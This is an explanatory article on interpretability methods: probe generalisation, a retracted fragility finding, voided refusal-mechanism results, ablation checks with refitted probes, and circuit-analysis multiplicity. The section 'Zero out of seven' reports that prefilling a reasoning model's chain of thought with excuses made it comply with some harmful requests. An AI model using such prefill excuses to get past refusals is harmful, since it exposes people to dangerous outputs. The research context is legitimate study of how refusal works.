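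Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both a counting rule and a nesting rule, or neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly using either rule. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to follow a matching opening one. The string "))((" satisfies only the counting rule. On strings like this, some models applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

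Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In some models, a head's attention to a token depended on whether the brackets up to that point had broken the nesting rule. Models that had such a head when tested on strings like those used in training were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. A similar pattern predicted behaviour in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

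Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns in the bracket models by forcing all heads to attend equally to every earlier token. Models with one type of nesting head then got worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, while models with the other type got better. Both types of head had predicted the rule equally well, even though the second type interfered with it.

The same ablation lowered accuracy on training-type strings by only 0.6% on average, though accuracy near its ceiling can hide partial damage, which is a problem in the next case. The ablation's effects on training-type and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), so an ablation that changes nothing on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter elsewhere. Descriptions of individual heads didn't always hold on the new strings either. A quarter of the heads of the second type switched to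 attending to the opposite set of tokens.

These models have at most three layers, and Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules beforehand and had hundreds of trained models to compare. Someone studying one large model has neither advantage, so the result shows that such predictions are possible, but not how often they would work in practice.

### A procedure for choosing test inputs

The invented team from the first section can use these cases to plan its tests. Its refused requests were all about weapons, and its answered requests were all about cooking.

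The team should list what varies with the label. Topic is the obvious candidate, but length, tone and the source of the requests may also differ between the classes. A classifier given only the wording can reveal links the team hasn't thought of. The team should also list what never varied, such as language or the number of turns in the conversation, because these constants limit where the result applies even though they can't predict the label.

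**Break each link in turn.** To separate refusal from topic, the team adds requests that fill the empty cells:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Original requests | Added: the history of the longbow |
| Cooking | Added: how to poison a guest's soup | Original requests |

The labels must come from what the model does, since it might answer a request that the team expected it to refuse. A probe that detects only topic will be right on all the original requests and wrong on all the added ones. If the added requests make up 10% of the test set, that probe is still 90% accurate overall, so the team should report accuracy for each cell separately.

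*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to start with links that correspond to a rival explanation. In its machine translation example, a model's internal signal could represent gender directly or represent profession as a stand-in for gender. Both readings are reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on new inputs can distinguish them. Writing down those predictions before running the test prevents the team from explaining away a failure.

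When a probe fails on the added requests, a drop in accuracy with an unchanged AUROC points to a misplaced threshold. If AUROC drops too, the team can train a new probe on some of the added requests and test it on the others. If the new probe succeeds, the activations contain the information and the original probe was relying on something else. If it also fails, the cause remains unclear, as with any low probe score. If the team adds the new requests to the training data to repair the original probe, the next test needs another kind of change, such as a third topic.

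If the probe passes, the team can claim only that a linear probe at layer 20 separates refused from answered English requests about weapons and cooking, including harmless requests about weapons and harmful ones about cooking. A company that wants to run the probe on French conversations would have to test it on them first.

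## A layer comparison that shrank after rescaling

A probe's accuracy can't show much further change once it is near its ceiling. OLMo-2 1B is a public language model with 16 layers, and its developers released checkpoints, which are copies saved at regular points during training. Probes that tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones were about 95% accurate after 4,000 training steps and stayed there for the next 32,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposed a second measure, fragility, to detect changes that accuracy misses. Version 1 of the preprint, which had passed only its author's checks, reported that late layers were far more robust than early ones. Most of that difference came from the size of the activations.

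### How much noise a probe can take

The sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After training a probe on each layer, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to every number in the test activations and scores the same probe again. The *critical noise* of layer $\ell$ is the lowest noise level that pushes accuracy below 60%:

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

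Here $A$ is accuracy, $f_\ell$ is the probe, $h_\ell$ is the activation, and $S$ contains five noise levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A layer whose probe survives all five gets a critical noise of 10. A higher critical noise means that the layer is more robust.

| Training step | Average probe accuracy | Critical noise, early layers | Critical noise, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
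| 10,000 | 94.3% | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 95.0% | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.4% | 1.8 | 10.0 |

Early layers seemed to grow more fragile while accuracy barely moved, and late layers ended up with a robustness score about 5.6 times that of early ones (10.0 versus 1.8). The measure was designed to get around a ceiling, but the late layers sat at its own cap of 10 throughout, so the table can't show how robust they were or whether they changed.

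### Two layers that differ only in size

Suppose an early layer places the two kinds of sentence at +0.5 and −0.5 along the probe's direction, with the decision threshold at zero. Noise of size $\sigma$ shifts each score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probe's accuracy is then $\Phi(0.5/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 60% when $\sigma$ reaches about 2.0.

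Now suppose a late layer is an exact copy of the early one with every number multiplied by 8. It contains the same information, equally well separated. But the sentences now lie at +4 and −4, so noise of about 15.8 is needed to lower accuracy to 60%.

To remove the effect of size, a researcher can divide the noise by the layer's RMS (root mean square), which is the square root of the average squared number in its activations. If the early layer has an RMS of 1, the late one has an RMS of 8:

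| | Early layer | Late layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact noise for 60% accuracy | 2.0 | 15.8 | 8 |
| Critical noise on the five-level grid | 3 | 10 (cap) | 3.3 |
| Critical noise on a grid extended to 30 and 100 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Exact noise divided by RMS | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

In the real model, the RMS grows about eightfold from early to late layers, so we would expect a large raw ratio even if all layers were equally robust.

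### The correction and what survives it

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026), a methods note, reports that RMS normalisation reduces the ratio of late to early critical noise from 7–15 to about 1.8–2, and that the ordering fails at 8 of the 37 checkpoints. Average critical noise had seemed to drop from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy levelled off. The normalised values are roughly flat, at about 13.8 and 15.0, so Reblitz-Richardson withdraws the claim of a decline.

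The remaining twofold ratio may not reflect a real difference between layers either, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that it does. RMS corrects for an activation's overall size but not for how the variance is spread across it. One very large value raises the RMS and therefore the noise added to all the other values.

The methods note misdescribes the original claim in two ways. It states that version 1 found late layers far more fragile, but version 1 claimed they were more robust, which is what a late-to-early ratio above 1 means. The note also gives 10.0 against 1.8 as an example of a ratio between 7 and 15, but that ratio is 5.6. The 7-to-15 range appears in the revised preprint and probably comes from the grid extended to 100, on which late layers can score above 10. The average of 18.3 must come from such a grid, since an average cannot exceed the cap.

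The erratum appeared as that revised version. Reblitz-Richardson recommends in the new abstract using normalised noise for comparisons between layers and raw noise for comparisons within a layer. The abstract presents the scale problem as a confound that the paper identifies and corrects, but it doesn't mention that version 1 treated the gradient as a finding, so a reader who sees only the new version could miss that anything was withdrawn.

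Without the decline, the paper has weaker support for its main argument, that fragility keeps changing after accuracy stops changing. The strongest remaining evidence is a comparison of three copies of the model, each trained further on a different text collection. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three, but average critical noise was 7.38 after training on fables, 6.94 after Darwin, and 5.63 after repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong".

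Those averages are what we would get if 6, 7 and 10 of the 16 layers were fragile, with every fragile layer at a critical noise of 3 and every other layer at 10. The whole effect would then be three or four layers moving by one step on a coarse grid. Reblitz-Richardson considers raw noise safe here because each comparison stays within one layer. However, the withdrawn decline also came from comparing the same layers at different points in training, and normalisation removed it. Further training on different texts might also change the size of a layer's activations, so this comparison needs the normalised measure.

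A second fragility result from the same programme also depended on scale. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares probes for single moral themes with probes for moral dilemmas. Average critical noise was 5.02 for single themes, 3.81 for all dilemmas pooled and 3.55 for dilemmas split by type, which suggested that finer distinctions were less robust. This gradient disappeared after normalisation, which raised the single-theme average to 10.0. If that experiment used the original five-level grid, 10.0 is the highest value it could record, and this limit could be hiding a remaining difference.

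### How the error came to light

Version 1 described the control that later overturned its finding. In the limitations section, Reblitz-Richardson wrote that activation sizes vary across layers and checkpoints, that a gradient that vanished under normalised noise would undercut the finding, and that this control had not yet been run. He defended raw noise by arguing that every comparison stayed within a single layer and checkpoint, but the comparison of late layers with early ones did not. The paper's experiments took about six hours on one laptop, so lack of compute probably wasn't what kept the control from being run.

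A fresh reading of the programme's record of claims caught the problem after publication. Reblitz-Richardson writes that the same result had been reviewed many times in earlier working sessions without being flagged. The methods note sets out a written protocol for checking measurements, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the note does not show that the protocol would have caught the error in advance.

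### A decomposition that summed to 3.05

The note also covers several results, from a study of how chat models decide to refuse harmful requests, that the programme voided before publishing them as findings. In one analysis, Reblitz-Richardson tried to work out how much each component of OLMo-3 7B contributes to the refusal direction. The components are the initial embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs (the other main type of block in a transformer).

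Each block adds its output to a running total, so the contributions along the refusal direction should add up to the amount measured in the model. Dividing the sum by the measured amount should give 1, but it gave 3.05. The programme's acceptance rule set a minimum of 0.90 for this ratio but no maximum, so it could catch missing contributions but not overcounting.

The analysis overcounted because OLMo-3 normalises each block's output before adding it to the running total, and the analysis had used the outputs from before normalisation. Suppose the attention heads output 6 along the refusal direction and an MLP outputs 2, and normalisation shrinks each to 1. The true total is 2, but the analysis would give 8, four times the true total. It would also attribute 25% of the total to the MLP instead of 50%. In OLMo-3, the MLPs' share rose from 23% to 38% after the correction, so dividing everything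 by 3.05 would not have fixed the result.

Reblitz-Richardson multiplied each contribution by the scaling the model applies to it, which brought the ratio to 0.9999. The new acceptance rule requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. Even a two-sided rule can pass a faulty decomposition if an overestimate in one component cancels an underestimate in another. The programme also tested the scaling step directly and found it accurate to about one part in a billion.

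The programme's earlier papers did not contain this error because they did not use this kind of decomposition. On Llama and Qwen models, which normalise a block's input instead of its output, the uncorrected method gives a ratio of about 1.

### An asymmetry that depended on the layer

Another voided result was an apparent difference between Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests to add or remove harmful content at a chosen layer. The asymmetry score is positive if adding harmful content affects refusal more than removing it, and it equals 1 if removing it has no effect.

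At layer 16, the score was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 1.61. It seemed that harmful content could trigger refusal in Llama but that removing the content did not stop it.

Repeating the intervention at other layers showed that removing harmful content from Llama consistently weakened refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, the effect was close to zero (−0.014), which suggests that Llama's refusal is largely fixed by then and the intervention comes too late. OLMo still responded strongly at layer 16, so using the same layer number had compared the two models at different stages of the refusal decision.

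At layer 12, where both models still responded, Llama's score was −0.28 and OLMo's was −0.54. Llama's interval (−0.47 to +0.03) includes zero. The methods note gives no interval for the remaining gap of 0.26 between the models. Reblitz-Richardson no longer claims that Llama has a latch.

The replacement numbers also need some caution. The measured effect of removing harmful content from Llama at layer 12 was −0.11 in one run and −0.57 in a fuller one. OLMo's score also changed considerably between two layers, even though its refusal could still be changed at both. A claim about the whole model needs scores from several layers, because each score describes only the response at its own layer.

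### Zero out of seven

A third result appeared to show that GPT-OSS-20B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, could be persuaded to refuse harmless requests but not to comply with harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. When the opening called the request harmful, the model refused all 7 harmless requests. When the opening excused the request, the model complied with none of the 7 harmful ones. The asymmetry score was a perfect 1.0, and its interval had zero width.

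That interval came from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling seven failures always gives seven failures, so the interval would have zero width whatever the true success rate. Reblitz-Richardson applies the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound after zero successes in $n$ trials at about $3/n$. For seven trials that is 0.43. The rule is an approximation for larger samples, and the exact bound, from solving $(1-p)^7 = 0.05$, is 0.35. If the excuse worked on one harmful request in three, seven trials would still all fail about 6% of the time.

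The choice of requests also biased the comparison. GPT-OSS-20B already refused the harmful requests firmly, so an excuse could push it partway towards compliance without changing any answers. The usual remedy is to test requests that the model refuses about half the time, but GPT-OSS-20B almost always refused or almost always answered all but 5.6% of requests.

Reblitz-Richardson instead wrote a series of excuses from weak to strong. A strong one made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat test. With ten requests, the 95% interval for the first result is about 31% to 83%, so the result shows that refusals can be reversed but gives only a rough estimate of how often.

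The activations also shifted steadily along the refusal direction as the excuses got stronger, but they shifted at least as far along about one in five random directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies only on the changed answers, though the shift at first seemed to support the result too.

A ceiling effect can also make a working intervention look ineffective. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped content between requests in Llama, the changes in refusal had no consistent sign, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same swap consistently changed Llama's moral judgements, a positive control showing that the intervention worked. Llama had already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests in the test, leaving little room for an increase. A calculation on the saved results showed that no feasible number of extra requests would settle the question, so the programme didn't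 run them.

### A positive control that looked like a random direction

The fourth result concerned whether the refusal direction lies in the *moral subspace*, a three-dimensional part of activation space that carries moral content. The test projects a unit direction onto the subspace and measures the projection's length, which is 1 if the direction lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular. As a positive control, the programme held out each known moral direction in turn and projected it onto the span of the others. The null distribution came from random directions drawn to match the variation in the activations.

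*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the companion paper on refusal, uses directions known to carry moral content as positive controls. At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, these controls score between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Without them, a low score for the refusal direction at that token could have been mistaken for evidence that refusal has nothing to do with moral content.

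The cause is that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the *participation ratio*,

$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal component. Fifteen equal variances give a ratio of 15, while a single dominant one gives a ratio near 1. At this token it is 14.7, although the activation contains thousands of numbers. A random direction in a space with 14.7 effective dimensions has a typical projection of about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ onto a three-dimensional subspace. With 4,096 equally used dimensions, it would be about 0.03.

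The controls projected roughly as much as a typical random direction, which scores about 0.45. Reblitz-Richardson's methods note slightly overstates the result by describing the controls as projecting below where random directions do, because 0.557 is the null's 95th percentile. The result still disqualifies the test at that token, since the test can't distinguish a moral direction from a random one.

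The companion paper also overinterprets these numbers by treating 0.45, 0.557 and the range 0.41 to 0.51 as three independent estimates that agree on about 15 effective dimensions. The methods note rejects this because 0.45 is a prediction of a typical value, while 0.557 is a 95th percentile. The comparison shows only that the numbers are of a plausible size.

Reblitz-Richardson proposes running the projection test at a token where the activations vary in more directions, or using a different test. At the last token, the programme could still measure the angle between the refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction taken from the same token. The programme had begun to reject any position with a participation ratio below 30, but that rule can reject usable positions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio at the corresponding token was only 12.8, yet the positive control scored 0.53 against a null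 of 0.48. The note therefore uses the comparison between control and null as the deciding check.

All these cases come from one research programme with four main models, and the note demonstrates each kind of failure on only one or two of those models. Some of the remedies also carry risks. For example, rescaling every number in an activation separately can remove real structure along with the artefacts. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the note lists only failures that somebody caught, so it gives no estimate of how many the programme missed.

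## Ablated directions that a refitted probe recovers

Researchers often train a probe for some property, ablate the probe's direction and run the model again. If the model gets much worse at its task, they conclude that it needed the property; otherwise, they conclude that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information about the property from the layer. If performance doesn't change, the ablation may have failed to remove that information.

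In the preprint *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested that assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe was almost always as accurate as the old one had been before the ablation.

### One copy out of two

Ablating a probe's unit direction $\hat{w}$ turns an activation $h$ into $h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$. Suppose $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is the probed property and equals +1 or −1. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has the direction $(1, 0)$. Ablating that direction gives $h' = (0, y)$, so the old probe scores every input 0, but a new probe with the direction $(0, 1)$ recovers $y$ perfectly.

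The model's later layers may also rely on only one of the two copies of $y$. Ablating the first copy leaves $y$ in the layer, but it damages the model if the later layers use that copy. If they use the second, the ablation has no effect, even if the model can't do its task without $y$.

The example depends on how the probe weights the two copies. A probe that weighted both numbers equally would have the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and ablating it would remove both copies. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of two classes. After the ablation, the difference is $\delta - (\hat{w} \cdot \delta)\,\hat{w}$, which is zero only if $\hat{w}$ is parallel to $\delta$. Real probes seldom meet this condition. Logistic regression also takes into account how noisy each number is, so its direction usually differs from that of $\delta$ and some separation remains. If there is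 little noise, that separation may be enough for a new probe.

### What the refitted probes recovered

Jiang used three tasks in which the model must keep track of a known quantity:

- In Parity, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each step whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as a series of swaps and rotations rearranges them. There are six possible orders.
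- In Dyck, it tracks how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained some four-layer models on the tasks from scratch and further trained pretrained models, mainly Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the same tasks. Mamba carries a running summary along the sequence instead of using attention. Jiang repeated the training with four random seeds.

In one case, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. In another, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases, counting each seed of each task and model combination as a separate case. A Dyck probe scores 11 possible depths, and the differences between those scores depend on up to ten directions. Even with all of these directions deleted, a new probe recovered the depth.

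Accuracies this close to 1 can hide a partial loss of signal, as they did for the saturated probes in the previous case. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) avoids this problem because its probes predict a graded rating, which it calls energy, and scored well below their ceiling. In one text-embedding model, removing the learned direction lowered $R^2$ from 0.791 to 0.499. Much but not all of the signal survived, so researchers should report how much a refitted probe recovers as well as whether it recovers anything. Refitting a probe after ablation checks the ablation, whereas refitting on resampled data tests whether the direction is stable.

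The clearest sign that something was wrong came from Mamba-130M on Parity. At the last layer, a probe read parity with 97.9% accuracy, yet ablating its direction cost the model almost nothing. Jiang measures the cost as a relative loss,

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

which is 0 if the ablation does no damage and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. Here it was 0.0002. But only a normalisation step and the output layer come after the last layer. The model could still answer, so parity must still have been in the activation.

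An earlier analysis of the same model also indicated that the activation at the answer position matters to the task. Jiang copied this activation from a run on one string into a run on another, one layer before the end. This restored about 97% of the difference between the two runs' output scores for the correct answer. Because Jiang copied the whole activation, the result does not show which directions in it matter.

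### Removing directions until no probe succeeds

That one projection may not be enough has been known since at least 2020. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in *Null It Out* (2020) that new classifiers can often recover a property after a single projection, because several directions may each carry part of it. They proposed *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
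2. Project the activations onto the probe's null space, which removes every direction the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Combine the projections into one matrix $P$ and replace $h$ with $Ph$ while the model runs.

With $h = (y, y)$, the first round might remove $(1, 0)$ and the second $(0, 1)$, after which nothing is left to read.

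In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They kept removing directions until the latest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class. This work is a clear predecessor of Jiang's method, so Jiang's result mainly measures how badly the shortcut of removing only one direction can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes amnesic probing as projecting out one probe direction, although it does state the assumption that the erasure works.

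INLP has the opposite weakness, since it can remove so many directions that the model would fail regardless of what information they carried. Removing $k$ random directions from an activation of $d$ numbers leaves, on average, $(d-k)/d$ of its squared length. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions to erase syntactic relations from BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. Removing that many random directions would leave about 4% of the squared length on average.

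They therefore compared each erasure with the removal of equally many random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before any removal:

| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
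| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The drop in word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7% is weak evidence that BERT uses syntactic relations, because random removal did nearly as much damage. The smaller drop for broad parts of speech is much better evidence that BERT uses them. The last row is a credible negative result. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction.

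*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports a reproduction in which random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties tested. For syntactic relations, accuracy was 8.7% after INLP and 4.7% after random removal. INLP had applied 779 projections, more than the activation has dimensions.

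*Mean projection*, which doesn't need repeated probes, gave clearer results. For each class, it removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average of that class. Syntactic relations have 41 classes, so this takes 41 projections. A refitted probe's accuracy fell from 77% to 14%, close to the 11% from always guessing the most common relation. Word prediction fell only to 79%, compared with 94% after 41 random projections, so the loss is much easier to attribute to the erased property. LEACE, a related method proven to remove all linear information about a property, performed similarly.

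*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one mean projection hid gender information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

### The reversed conclusion

When Jiang replaced the single ablation with INLP, the relative losses in the two pretrained models were 0.71 and 0.89. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions caused losses below 0.03. On a yes-or-no task with a clean accuracy of 98%, a relative loss of 0.89 would leave the model at about 55%. Activations that had looked irrelevant to the task therefore accounted for most of the models' performance on it.

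The four-layer models show why the random comparison matters. Each cell gives the average relative loss after erasing the tracked quantity, followed by the loss after removing an equally large random subspace:

| Model | Parity | S3 | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95% / 0.1% | 97% / 4% | 93% / 59% |
| Mamba | 46% / 0% | 97% / 1% | 70% / 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 97% / 0% | 98% / 2% | 85% / 35% |

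For Dyck, the erasure removed most of the layer's 128 dimensions. The 93% loss is still larger than 59%, but the transformer would have lost much of its ability whatever information those dimensions carried. Mean projection might give a clearer result because it would need only 11 projections, one for each depth.

The Parity and S3 results are less informative than they look. In these small models, Jiang erased both quantities at the last layer, the only one where they were fully readable. If only normalisation and a linear output layer follow, an erasure that stops every linear probe from reading a quantity should also stop the output layer from reading it. Losses near 100% then mostly confirm that the erasure worked. By the same reasoning, Mamba's 46% loss on Parity is surprisingly low. Its standard deviation across four seeds is 40 points, so the erasure may have been incomplete in some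 runs, or normalisation may have made parity readable again.

Ablating a single direction hid real effects in the pretrained models, but it can also lead to overclaiming. In Jiang's earlier analysis, ablating one direction in a small transformer cut accuracy on Dyck by 64 percentage points. The comparison used 200 random directions, chosen from 10,000 candidates because the activations varied about as much along them as along the probe's direction. Ablating these had almost no effect, so the model depended on something in the probe's direction. But if a new probe can still read the depth after the ablation, accuracy didn't fall because the depth was missing from the layer. Later layers may rely on the ablated copy of the depth, or the direction may carry something else they use.

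A claim about the direction itself doesn't require refitting the probe. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated one direction in all 80 layers of a language model to test whether a behaviour it calls derailing would persist. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour. This experiment can support the paper's conclusion that the direction carries most of the behaviour. A claim that the model needs the information a probe reads from that direction would require evidence that the ablation removed that information.

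### Two faults that raise no error message

Jiang also describes two mistakes in the measuring code that can produce a plausible number without any warning. The first is training the probe on one tensor (an array of numbers) and ablating its direction in another. For example, a block's output has the same length as the running total that the model adds it to, so the code will run on either.

In the earlier analysis, ablating a single direction in Mamba-130M caused an average loss of at most 5 percentage points on Dyck at any layer, and Jiang concluded that the model had no fragile layer. Jiang later attributed that conclusion to ablating a different tensor from the one the probe was trained on. When the probe was trained on the same tensor that was ablated, the relative loss reached 46% at layer 19. Converting the earlier figure to this relative scale would raise it by less than a point.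 The largest loss for Pythia-160M fell, from 81 percentage points to a relative loss of 30%, though the revision may have included other changes.

Even on the right tensor, the single ablation was misleading about the last layers. The loss it caused in Mamba on Dyck fell from 46% at layer 19 to 0.7% at layer 23, the final layer, while probe accuracy rose to 99%. The model still had to compute the depth from that final activation, so the smaller loss can't mean that the information was no longer needed there.

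The second mistake concerns *standardisation*. Before training a probe, researchers often subtract the mean $\mu_i$ from each number in the activation and divide by its standard deviation $s_i$. If the probe's weights on these standardised numbers are $u_i$, its score is

$$\sum_i u_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu_i}{s_i} = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{s_i}\,h_i + \text{constant}.$$

The direction to ablate in the original activation is therefore $u_i/s_i$, scaled to length one. Suppose the weights $u$ are $(1, 1)$ and the standard deviations $s$ are $(1, 10)$. The correct direction is then proportional to $(1, 0.1)$. Ablating $(1, 1)$ instead turns an activation $(a, b)$ into $((a-b)/2,\ (b-a)/2)$, and the old probe's score still varies as $0.45(a-b)$.

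Running the old probe on the edited activations can catch both mistakes. After a correct ablation, the old probe must give every input the same score, apart from rounding. If its scores still vary, the code has removed the wrong thing and the model's behaviour isn't worth interpreting. If they don't vary, a refitted probe can show whether the property remains elsewhere in the layer.

The choice of layer can also produce misleading results. On Dyck, several layers of the small models had a probe accuracy of exactly 1.000, so picking the best layer meant breaking a tie. For the small Mamba model, the tie-break picked layer 2 for two seeds, where the relative loss was 0.12 to 0.14, and layer 3 for two others, where it was 0.000. The difference came from comparing different layers, though it looked like variation between training runs. Jiang now uses the earliest layer within half a percentage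 point of the best accuracy.

### What linear erasure leaves open

INLP stops when its linear probes fail, but the model may be able to use information that those probes miss. Suppose an activation is $(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is their product $ab$. Both classes have an average activation of $(0, 0)$. If the four combinations are equally common, logistic regression gives both numbers a weight of zero and the probe can only guess, even though some linear rules would get three of the four combinations right. INLP would then stop before removing anything, but a later layer could still recover the property by multiplying the two numbers.

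BERT's later layers may recover information erased from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from single layers and trained new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, those probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. A team that wants an erasure to last through the rest of a model therefore needs to refit probes at later layers too.

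*Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes an erasure method for nonlinear information. The method trains a neural-network classifier and computes its gradient, which shows how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the activation. It then uses the gradient to choose a separate projection for each activation. This covers more than INLP does, but a different classifier may still recover the information after the first one fails.

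Comparing the erasure with the removal of random subspaces of the same size controls for the number of directions removed, but not for what other information those directions encode. For example, a word's grammatical role is correlated with its position in the sentence, so erasing one may erase part of the other. Elazar and colleagues tested for such damage by giving BERT the correct labels back after the erasure and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for syntactic relations, which suggests that erasing syntactic relations had also removed much other information.

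## Circuits and features that change when fitted again

Refitting can check more than an ablation. Papers usually present a single fit of a circuit or a set of features, so readers can't tell whether a conclusion holds for every reasonable choice of data, random seed and settings, or whether half of those choices would lead to a contradictory result.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In August 2026, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the same circuit in thousands of ways. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the task was *indirect object identification*. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published code:

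| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method for scoring the connections between components | 7 |
| Ablation method, which sets what replaces a removed signal | 7 |
| Way of altering prompts to supply replacement signals | 4 |
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Only five of the ablation methods use altered prompts, so the choices of ablation method and altered prompt have 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Multiplying by the other options gives 18,480 analyses. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 analyses with a conclusion.

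A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, modelled on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The statement gives the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

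$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that gave statement $c$. Suppose that five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. They form 45 pairs, of which 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 0.69.

Mahale's flip rate was 0.73 (95% interval 0.725 to 0.738), above the limit of 0.20 that Mahale had registered before the main run. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers produces the behaviour. The next most common, reached in 28%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. The interval is narrow because there are so many analyses, but it doesn't cover options that Mahale left out.

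The study is a single-author preprint checked only by its author, and it covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a repeat on another model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it.

### Which analyses deserve a vote

An option's presence in published code is weak evidence that it suits the question. The circuits in this study had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges (connections between components). A third of all the conclusions came from 10-edge circuits, which were about 51% accurate, little better than guessing between two names. Few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation.

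At the other extreme, a 10,000-edge circuit contains 31% of the model's edges. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same conclusion, almost certainly "early layers, distributed", since no other conclusion is both common enough and suited to circuits that large. If so, they account for 87% of the analyses behind the most common conclusion. A circuit of that size probably touches nearly every component, so calling it an early-layer circuit isn't very informative. Much of the disagreement between early-layer and late-layer conclusions therefore comes from comparing huge circuits with tiny ones.

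The choice of metric also skewed the results. Analyses using comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit hurts the model, found a circuit in all but 13 of 3,960 cases. Those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, found one in 877. As a result, 52% of the conclusions came from comprehensiveness instead of the planned 25%.

Mahale reports how the flip rate changes under stricter comparisons. The last row below is a calculation from the flip rates that the preprint gives for each circuit size:

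| Pairs compared | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73% |
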